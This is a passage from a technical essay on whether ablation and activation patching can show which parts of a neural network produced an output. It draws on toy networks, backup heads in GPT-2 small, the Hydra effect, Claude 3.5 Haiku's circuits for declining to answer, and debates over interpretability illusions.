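direct effect of A1 = B in the unaltered run − B with A1 removed and A2 held at its unaltered value

In the backup network, removing A1 makes A2 rise to relu(1 − 0) = 1, so B stays at 1 and the total effect is 1 − 1 = 0. If we hold A2 at 0 when we remove A1, B falls to 0, and the direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1. So A1 produced the whole output, although the output didn't depend on it. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes this approach to pre-emption as asking whether the effect would depend on the cause if we somehow ignored the backup.

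In the redundant network, changing A1 has no effect on B whether or not we hold A2 fixed, because A2 stays at 1 either way and keeps B at 1. Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts, lets us hold other variables only at the values they actually had. On that definition, A1 alone is a cause of B in the backup network, but in the redundant network only A1 and A2 together are. Earlier versions of the definition allowed other settings, such as A2 = 0, and would count each part as a cause by itself. That result fits Hall's principle of Intrinsicness better, since A1 would have been a cause of B if A2 had not been there.

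Whether an output depends on a part also varies with what we count as the output. Suppose a head contributes 1 to GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, and nothing compensates for its loss. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference but doesn't change the model's choice of word, which is still "Mary".

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) identifies 21 attention heads in Qwen-VL 7B, an image-and-text model, that favour an answer from general knowledge over what the image shows. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, removing any one head alone would not have changed it. Single removals still reduced that answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. So a part can help to produce an answer that does not depend on it, even without a backup to take over its role. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

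### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of something like the backup network is the circuit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, then removed them all at once to check for others they might have missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name directly to the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

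Before the removal, the eight backups were already active, but in different ways. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their earlier outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had been making up part of the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each head alone.

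The response was also specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. They then ranked heads by how much more important each became after a removal. The ranking's score for identifying the backups was 0.94 after removing the name movers and about 0.40 after removing the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance.

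Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part as long as the rest of the network is intact. We can see why by adding to the backup network a part A3 that is always zero. On the input x = 1, A2 and A3 are both 0, and removing either one leaves B unchanged. If A1 is missing, removing A2 lowers B, but removing A3 still has no effect.

They conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must also say how responsibility shifts when a circuit fails. That is right if we want to know what the model would do after damage. But a completely dormant backup does not help explain what produced "Mary" in the unaltered run. GPT-2 small's backups do help explain it, since together they were already contributing 0.57.

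### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded how the score of the model's preferred next word changed.

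They also measured each layer's direct effect on that score. For most layers and prompts, removing the layer lowered the score by less than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one of their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before.

Later attention layers provided part of the compensation. Late MLP layers provided another part, because they normally lower the score of the model's preferred word and lowered it less after the removal. At middle layers, the two together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer lowered the score by only about 30% of that layer's direct effect.

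Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. But the Chinchilla model also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts even without dropout, which would encourage the same robustness, but they call this conjecture.

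An attention layer can affect the output of the intact network even if later circuits compensate when it is removed. Hall's distinction gives a fairly clear answer about which is responsible for the output in the unaltered run. The attention layer helped to produce it, and the later circuits did so only to the extent that they were already contributing. Their compensation explains why removing the layer made so little difference.

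In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They tested several families of models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Later parts often partly made up for a missing head, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the right word even scored higher without the head.

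Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. The output of a head that supports the right word often points the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing the head makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which leaves the other contributions larger than before. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this effect, and observed it even in a final layer, where no later parts could respond. In GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the divisor fixed, so rescaling is not the main reason for them.

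### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on when an experimenter removes a part. In their view, the parts that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed part, and its removal leaves their effect unopposed.

A third toy network shows the difference. Let A1 = 2, A2 = −A1/2 and B = A1 + A2, so that B = 1. Removing A1 brings both A2 and B to 0, a total effect of 1. If A2 is held at −1 when A1 is removed, B falls to −1, so the direct effect is 2. The total effect is smaller because A2 no longer subtracts 1 from B, which can look as if A2 has repaired half the damage. This is not pre-emption, since B depends on A1.

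Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models, with pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer "true" or "false". The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values instead of simply removing them. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite answer. They propose that the contribution of a later part r follows a straight line:

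contribution of r = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what r contributes when the core neurons carry no information about the answer, and γ is how strongly r responds to them. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. The researchers selected 81 later parts for their apparent connection with truth or falsity. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In the "Mary" circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

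This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a straight line doesn't rule out pre-emption. If we lower A1 gradually from 1 to 0 in the backup network, A2 also rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. To tell whether a part is a backup or a counterweight, we also need to know what it contributes in the unaltered run. In one of Ahmad and colleagues' examples, a neuron in the model Gemma opposed the right answer in the unaltered run and began to support it only as the core signal was weakened and reversed. GPT-2 small's backups, as a group, already supported the right name in the unaltered run. They can still be counterweights in the sense of having a negative γ, which means only that they contribute less when the name movers contribute more.

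The true-or-false experiments cover only one task, so counterweights may not explain self-repair in general. Complete pre-emption, where the backup contributes nothing until the other part fails, seems rarer in real networks than the word "backup" suggests.

### What a search by ablation misses

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who look for causes by removing one part at a time will systematically miss some of them. His main worry is overdetermination. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both drive a third that predicts the names of countries. If the third neuron is already close to its maximum, removing either of the others barely changes its activation, so researchers could wrongly discard both.

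Mueller admits that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He says contributions usually add up, so each part makes some measurable difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) later reported that the "Mary" circuit contains "OR gates", where either of two inputs is enough. These were mostly between parts in nearby layers. But the paper also found "adder gates", where contributions accumulate.

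On pre-emption, Mueller says that simple ablation would find the part that did the work, A1, but not the backup, A2. That is true only if the compensation is incomplete. Suppose that A2 makes up a fraction r of what is missing:

A2 = r × relu(x − A1)

With x = 1, removing A1 now leaves B at r, so the total effect of A1 is 1 − r. If r is 0.7, as in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, ablating A1 has an effect of 0.3. If r is 1, as in the backup network, the effect is 0, and we miss A1 as well as A2. Even incomplete compensation can hide a part if researchers keep only effects above some threshold. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with the name movers by patching only each head's direct route to the logits, so the backup heads could not respond.

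*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual patching measure mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In the "Mary" circuit, components whose importance depends on the state of others can disappear from the results or look more important than they are.

The other problem Mueller raises is that dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy network with the same structure. It adds a value x to a second value, −x, so the output is always 0. The second value depends on x, and the output depends on the second value, since without it the output would be x. But removing x leaves the output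 at 0, because the second value then becomes 0 too.

Halpern gives conditions that guarantee that causation is transitive. One set requires that A can bring about every value of B, and that B lies on every path from A to C. A single neuron or head will rarely meet these conditions, because many other paths bypass it. The whole residual stream might, but it is too large and mixed to understand easily.

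### Where a feature for "the next number" comes from

Mueller's main example is Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already found a circuit of features for this behaviour. One feature in layer 3 promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in their circuit leads to it. They had kept only features that affected the final output.

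Mueller ran the same method again, but measured effects on the layer-3 feature instead of the output. This time he found the earlier features it depends on. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect lists of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features that detect commas and narrows to features that detect commas inside lists of numbers. He also found that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to numbers, and less to other kinds of sequence.

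The earlier features affect the feature for the next item, and that feature affects the answer. If each step is a case of production, then by Hall's principle of transitivity the number detectors are causes of "4", even if removing any one of them would barely change the output. An explanation of how the model arrived at "4" should therefore mention at least some of them, but it can't mention everything. Mueller also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. He recommends keeping the steps that most shorten the description of how the model works, and testing them on more varied text.

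Mueller thinks it may be enough to keep the parts that directly affect the output if someone only wants to edit or prune the model.

### What could a transformer conserve?

If defining causation as dependence misses some causes, an alternative is a theory like Salmon's, on which a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect. Mueller finds this appealing but asks what the quantity could be in a transformer. Some other networks carry a state vector from one word to the next, which might be that quantity, but a transformer has no obvious equivalent.

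The nearest thing a network has to a conserved quantity is probably the sum of contributions in the residual stream. If we hold the final division fixed, the logit of "Mary" is the sum of what all the parts have added to it, so at this last step we can say exactly how much each part contributed. But these amounts are not conserved at earlier steps. An attention head can copy Mary's name to a later position without removing it from the earlier one, and a later MLP layer can cancel what an earlier head wrote. A network can also double a number or set it to zero, which no physical process can do with energy. Salmon's idea of a connected process still makes sense in a network, since we can follow values from part to part, but we need something other than a conservation law to decide which connections count.

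Mueller therefore keeps the counterfactual approach. He argues that theories based on regular succession treat correlation as causation, and that it is hard to find evidence for the other alternatives beyond what a strong correlation would provide. Many of these theories arose because counterfactuals are hard to observe in settings such as medicine, where a patient cannot receive both the drug and the placebo at the same time. In a neural network, researchers can easily run the same input twice and change one value the second time.

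He recommends removing parts in combination, and also switching on parts that are normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears. In both the redundant network and the backup network, setting either A1 or A2 to 1 when x = 0 makes B become 1. This shows that either part can produce the output, which removing them one at a time did not show. To find out which of them produced it when x was 1, we have to look at the unaltered run, where A2 is 1 in the redundant network and 0 in the backup network.

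## Can a silent or suppressing part explain an output?

An output can also depend on a part that did not produce it, which is the reverse of what happened in the backup network. Suppose you switch off your phone before putting a baby down for a nap. A friend calls at two, and the baby sleeps until three. If you had left the phone on, the baby would have woken at two, so the long nap depends on your switching it off. But nothing passed from the phone to the baby. Philosophers call this double prevention, because you prevented the ringing that would have prevented the rest of the nap.

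If you forget to switch the phone off, it rings and the baby wakes. The ringing produces the waking through sound waves and the baby's ears. The waking also depends on your forgetting, which is an omission, the absence of an act that would have made a difference. In Hall's terms, your forgetting doesn't produce the waking. If you do switch the phone off, the baby's nap depends on that act, but the act doesn't produce the nap.

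### A network that declines by default

A toy network can have the same structure. K is 1 if the network has information about a name and 0 if it doesn't. D is a default push towards declining to answer:

D = relu(1 − K)

answer = 1 − 2D

If "answer" is positive, the network answers the question, and if it is negative, the network declines.

| | Known name | Unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 |
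| D | 0 | 1 |
| Answer | 1 | −1 |
| Answer if K had its other value | −1 | 1 |
| Answer with D set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with D set to 1 | −1 | −1 |

When the name is known, K keeps D at 0, just as switching off your phone kept it from ringing. Removing K lets D rise to 1 and changes the answer from 1 to −1, a total effect of 2. But if we hold D at 0 while we remove K, the answer stays at 1, so K's direct effect is zero. K affects the answer only through D, which contributes −2 × 0 = 0 when K is present.

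If we trace the answer back to what contributed to it, we find only the constant 1 in the last equation. That constant is the same for every name, so it can't explain why the network answered this time. A list of the active parts that feed the answer would therefore omit the reason the network answered.

Ablation reveals K but can miss D, because setting D to 0 changes nothing when it is already 0. If half the names are known, D's average is 0.5, and replacing D with that average lowers the answer to 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the average is treated as D's resting value, D counts as active even when it is 0.

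When the name is unknown, D is active and produces the answer, −1. K is silent, but the answer would have been 1 if K had been 1. K's silence is an omission, like forgetting to switch off a phone.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about, it apologises for not finding a record of him. Outside the chat format, though, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers attribute the apology to later training, which discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant.

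In the attribution graph for the Batkin question, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also promote declining, and they too appear to be on by default whenever a name occurs.

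On the Jordan question, features related to Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features and left them silent or less active. Other active features favoured the word "Basketball", some because of Jordan and some because the question contains the word "sport". These features help to explain why the model said "Basketball" instead of "Tennis". To explain why it didn't apologise, we also need to include the inhibited "can't answer" features.

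The researchers tested this account by changing the features. They also asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and for one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The unaltered model declined to name a paper by Batson, but for Karpathy it named a famous paper that he didn't write.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Activate "known answer" features | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
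| Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" features | It sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | It still didn't decline |
| Batson | Activate "known answer" features | It made up an answer |
| Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | It eventually declined |

The Karpathy example is the most interesting because the model made the mistake without any intervention. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the features that would have made the model decline to answer. An explanation that mentioned only what favoured that particular paper would not explain why the model guessed at all.

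These results support the circuit but don't establish all of it. Activating the "unknown name" features should have pushed the model towards declining the Jordan question, but this wasn't enough to make it decline. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. The circuit also matches the toy network only loosely, because some of the "can't answer" features were weaker on the Jordan question but not silent.

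### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs omit silent features by default, so a fully silent "can't answer" feature would not appear in the graph for the Jordan question. The method's developers acknowledge that explaining why a model hallucinates may require explaining why its "can't answer" features were inactive.

The researchers can add a silent feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Adding every silent feature is impractical, because the substitute network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and almost all are silent on any one prompt. They found the relevant ones by comparing questions about known and unknown people, and looking at features that were active on at least one question in each pair. They have also suggested looking for features that a single ablation would switch on. In the toy network, for example, ablating K would switch on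 D.

With their frozen attention patterns, the original graphs also miss suppression that redirects attention. Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving aside bias and error terms, the score is

attention score = sum over all pairs of a(q) × a(k) × w(q, k)

where a(q) is the activation of a feature at the position the head attends from, a(k) the activation of a feature at the position it may attend to, and w(q, k) the strength of their interaction in that head. If w(q, k) is negative, two active features together make the head less likely to attend.

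One of the researchers' examples is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Features for "yellow" and "banana" raise the attention scores of the heads that respond to a fit and lower those of the heads that respond to a clash. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and activated a "red" one in the input to these heads, the attention reversed and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

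This method can identify active features that explain why a head did *not* attend to a position, but researchers still have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. Positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attended to one may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others.

### A head that suppresses copying

An active part can suppress an output without silencing another part. The "Mary" circuit contains heads that make the right name less likely, even though the circuit's function is to produce that name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*.

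The researchers found that the head mostly counteracts copying. For example, earlier parts of the network may predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample from the 5% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, 80% fitted this pattern. In the sentence about Mary and John, copying a name is correct, so the same process lowers the logit of the right answer.

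The head's weights are also evidence of copy suppression. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. The researchers also removed everything the head does except copy suppression. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's whole direct effect, so they attribute the other 76.9% to copy suppression. They don't explain exactly when the head suppresses copying, or how strongly.

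Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "love" and "war" are the only candidates, with logits of 5 and 4, and the head lowers the logit of "love" to 3. The logit of "war" stays at 4, but the word's probability rises from 27% to 73%, because the network computes each probability relative to all the logits. The head is active and a connected series of steps leads from it to the change in probability, so it seems right to count it as a producer of "war". A search that keeps only parts that raise the logit of "war" would miss the head. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods can overlook negative components in this way.

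In the sentence about Mary and John, the head lowers the score of "Mary", but the model still outputs "Mary". The head helps explain why the logit difference is not larger. In an explanation of why the model outputs "Mary", the head is only an opposing influence that other heads outweighed.

Removing the name movers leaves this head with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair that follows to this head and another negative head, which lower the right name's score by less than before. Both heads are counterweights in the sense used by Ahmad and colleagues.

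Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is about to name Austin as the capital of Texas, one of these features lowers the score of "Austin". The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence in its outputs, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

### Dowe, Schaffer and Woodward

Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can be a cause. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Phil Dowe argues that it can't. He builds on Salmon's idea that a conserved quantity passes from cause to effect. A rock thrown at a window carries momentum to the glass. If you don't throw a rock, no such process connects you to the window, so you don't cause it to stay whole.

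Dowe calls prevention and omission "quasi-causation", and defines them by the genuine causation that would have occurred otherwise. In a standard case, A prevents B if A interacts with a process that would have caused B if A had not occurred. On this definition, the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku prevented an apology by acting on the process that would otherwise have led to one.

One of his reasons is that our intuitions about absences are inconsistent. Many people would say that someone helped to cause a terrorist attack by failing to report it. Hardly anyone would say that you caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic to save them from a shark. Theories that count absences as causes treat both cases alike, so they have to explain the difference in some other way, such as by what each person knew.

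Jonathan Schaffer, who wrote the opposing chapter, replies that causes are disconnected from their effects all the time. Pulling the trigger of a gun releases a catch that was holding back a spring. The spring, not the finger, supplies the energy that drives the firing mechanism. If Dowe is right, pulling the trigger never, strictly speaking, causes a gun to fire. Similarly, a nerve signal makes a muscle contract by releasing calcium, which moves a protein that was keeping the muscle's filaments from gripping each other.

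Dowe accepts consequences of this kind. Holding someone's head under water kills by keeping oxygen out, so he classes it as quasi-causation. But he says the distinction matters only in metaphysics, and that for practical purposes an absence can be a means to an end, a piece of evidence or part of an explanation. So even on Dowe's view, D's silence can help explain why the toy network produced an answer.

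His theory is also hard to apply to a network. A computer has to store and read a 0 just as it does a 1, so there may well be a physical connection on the chip from K through D to the answer. We can also replace D in the toy network with P = 1 − D, which makes the answer 2P − 1. All the answers stay the same, but now a known name makes P equal 1, and P raises the answer from −1 to 1, so double prevention has become ordinary production.

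For some parts, though, the difference between active and silent isn't arbitrary. Features have a natural resting value of 0, because researchers train them to be silent most of the time. It is less clear what it would mean for an attention head to be silent.

Woodward avoids these difficulties by requiring only that an effect depend on its cause. Both K and D count as causes on his theory because changing either can change the answer. In *Mechanisms revisited* (2011), Woodward argues that accounts of causation based on what actually happens along a physical path can't replace dependence when we describe how mechanisms behave. We can keep part of the appeal of those accounts by also saying where and when each difference is made. In the toy network, we can still trace the route from K through D to the answer, but at each step we ask what would have changed rather than what was passed along.

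Biologists already accept explanations with this structure. In François Jacob and Jacques Monod's operon model of gene regulation, a repressor protein keeps certain bacterial genes switched off, and lactose switches them on by disabling the repressor. But *Interventionist Omissions* (2022) uses this model to argue that some mechanistic explanations in biology contrast significantly with Woodward's theory, so the theory may not be the right account of such cases.

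If dependence is enough for causation, an output may also have far too many causes. Forcing almost any silent feature to a high enough value would probably change what Claude 3.5 Haiku writes. The answer "Basketball" would then depend on a huge number of features staying silent, most of them irrelevant.

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, suggests ranking causal relations by how sensitive they are. A causal relation is sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws the rock, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch only because of the promise, and we hesitate to call the scratch the cause. The relation between the rock's impact and the breaking is less sensitive, because it would hold in many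 other circumstances.

The "known answer" features meet this standard fairly well. Activating them made the model answer questions about both Batkin's sport and Batson's papers, so the relation holds for more than one prompt. The interventions had to be strong, which counts against the features, and two questions is a small sample. Still, there is more evidence for these features than for a silent feature chosen at random.

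### Must the parts named be active?

Given these cases, we can still reserve "produce" for active parts, as Dowe would, and think that an explanation sometimes has to mention silent ones. Schaffer and Woodward would go further and call the silent parts causes. On any of these views, the rule that an explanation need only name the active parts that fed the output is too narrow.

Relaxing the rule to allow active parts that work by suppression would solve part of the problem. K is active when the network answers a question about a known name, and so are the "known answer" features on the Jordan question. But this doesn't help when a part matters because it is inactive. The model declined to name a paper by Batson because its "can't answer" features were active, and naming those may be enough to explain the apology. To explain why it declined for Batson but not for Karpathy, though, we have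 to mention the "known answer" features, and none of those the researchers had identified was active on the Batson question.

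## Can experiments show which parts produced an output?

Ablation and patching both compare the unaltered run with an altered one. They can mislead us about the unaltered run if the altered one computes its output in a different way.

### A patch that works through an unused part

Suppose a network's state at some point is a pair of numbers, (d, s). The value of d is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, while s is 0 on every prompt. Later parts of the network use only s, and the output equals s. So d carries information about the prompt that the network never uses, and although changing s would change the output, s is the same on every prompt.

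If we copy the whole state from a source prompt, (1, 0), into the run on a base prompt, (−1, 0), the output stays at 0. But researchers often patch only one direction within a state, because features tend to be spread over many neurons. This replaces how far the state extends in that direction and leaves the rest alone. For the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the source extends 1/√2 and the base −1/√2, so

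patched state = (−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) × v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the output from 0 to 1 by moving part of a difference in d, which later parts don't use, into s. This transfer never happens in an unaltered run, but someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that v carries information about the prompt to the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They call a direction like d's "causally disconnected" because no value of it affects the output. They call a direction like s's "dormant" because giving it the values it takes on other prompts hardly affects the output, although some other value would.

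Their toy network turns its input x into three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₂ is dormant because it is 0 for every input. If we run the network on 1 and patch in h₃ from a run on 5, the state becomes (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we instead patch along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5, although only h₃ carried the input to the output in the unaltered run.

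### The same effect in GPT-2 small

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that determines which of the two name positions the name movers avoid. The inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 produce this signal. The researchers patched between prompts that differed only in whether Mary or John came first, so a successful patch should shift the model's output towards the wrong name. To find the best direction, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output.

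| Patched at the last word | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

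A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average. Patching the whole MLP layer shifted the logit difference slightly in favour of the right name, but patching one direction inside that layer removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of this effect, but the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues have other evidence that the model uses the residual stream direction.

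The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two active signals that normally cancel. We can describe the first example this way too. Let p = d + s and q = d − s, so that s = (p − q)/2. When d is 1 and s is 0, p and q are both 1, and their effects cancel. Whether the state contains one idle part and one ignored part, or two active parts that cancel, depends on how we divide it up.

Makelov and colleagues accept this about their toy network, but reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 small would have to mix numbers from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating heads contains a cancelling pair. On either reading, the layer as a whole contributed almost nothing to the position signal.

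### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how a network's representations are arranged.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion would also classify the real route as one. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this vector from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the real route seems to lose 80% of its effect.

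This figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and a shorter vector makes a weaker patch. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.

That doesn't fix the test, at least in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part from the mixture of h₁ and h₂ leaves a vector that points in the same direction, so the mixture also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6 and does better than the real route. Copying whole parts does distinguish the two. If we copy both h₁ and h₂ from the run on 5, the output stays at 1, whereas copying h₃ changes it to 5. In GPT-2 small, the comparable evidence is the −8% for the whole MLP layer, which this objection doesn't affect.

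Wu and colleagues also object that a search has failed if the direction it finds changes only 4% of answers. In their earlier work on another model, the figure was around 85%. They say the fall in logit difference can be misleading, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often supply the same signal. If three components each removed half of the logit difference, together they would change the answer.

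Wu and colleagues' own results give some support to this defence. When they searched each attention head in layer 8 separately for the position signal, no single head could change the model's answers. Heads 6 and 10 together changed fewer than 20% of the answers, while the output of all the layer's heads changed about 48%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many heads. If so, counting changed answers makes each head look irrelevant on its own, and finding what each contributed requires a finer measure.

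The two groups agree that such directions are probably common. Wu and colleagues would regard good examples as evidence of "latent causal structure", which could help to predict what a network might do in unusual circumstances. But a direction that was dormant in the unaltered run didn't help to produce that run's output.

### States that the network never enters

Without intervention, the toy network's hidden numbers always have the form (x, 0, x). Neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), the result of patching the real route, has this form. An experiment can therefore put a network into an unnatural state without being misleading.

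In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine how often patching produces states outside the network's natural range, and when this matters. Suppose the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces states outside the natural set for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

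They also tested three common methods on real networks. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaces activations with a reconstruction from features, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They note that some experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied features by as much as 15.

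An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if it differs from a natural one only in ways that don't affect later parts. It can be harmful if it activates a "hidden pathway", a route that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example of a network with three units that answers "A" whenever the units' total activation is positive. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, natural B inputs activate none, and unit 3 is inactive on all natural inputs.

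The experimenter now adds the average difference between A and B states to two B states. One altered state activates unit 1, as a natural A input might, and the other activates only unit 3. The network outputs "A" both times, so the outputs alone don't show that the second answer came through a route that no natural input uses.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 before the network answers "C", but after the patch it only has to exceed 0.75. Tests with a weak context signal would not reveal this change, and nobody can test every context.

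Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units an intervention switches on. They also modified distributed alignment search by adding a penalty that pulls altered states towards natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the difference between altered and natural states without making the patches less successful. They say this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and they have no general test for harmful cases.

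Whether an unnatural state undermines an experiment depends on what the experiment is meant to show. The patch that activated unit 3 is good evidence that the unit can make the network answer "A", but no evidence that it ever does so on a natural input.

### Patching and ablation measure different things

Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two tests of the same thing, a part's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they can disagree even without backups or hidden pathways. In his simplified model, each part adds some amount to a score, and the network's answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. Let c(A) and c(B) be what one part adds on prompts A and B. In a run on B,

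change from patching in the value from A = c(A) − c(B)

change from ablating the part to zero = −c(B)

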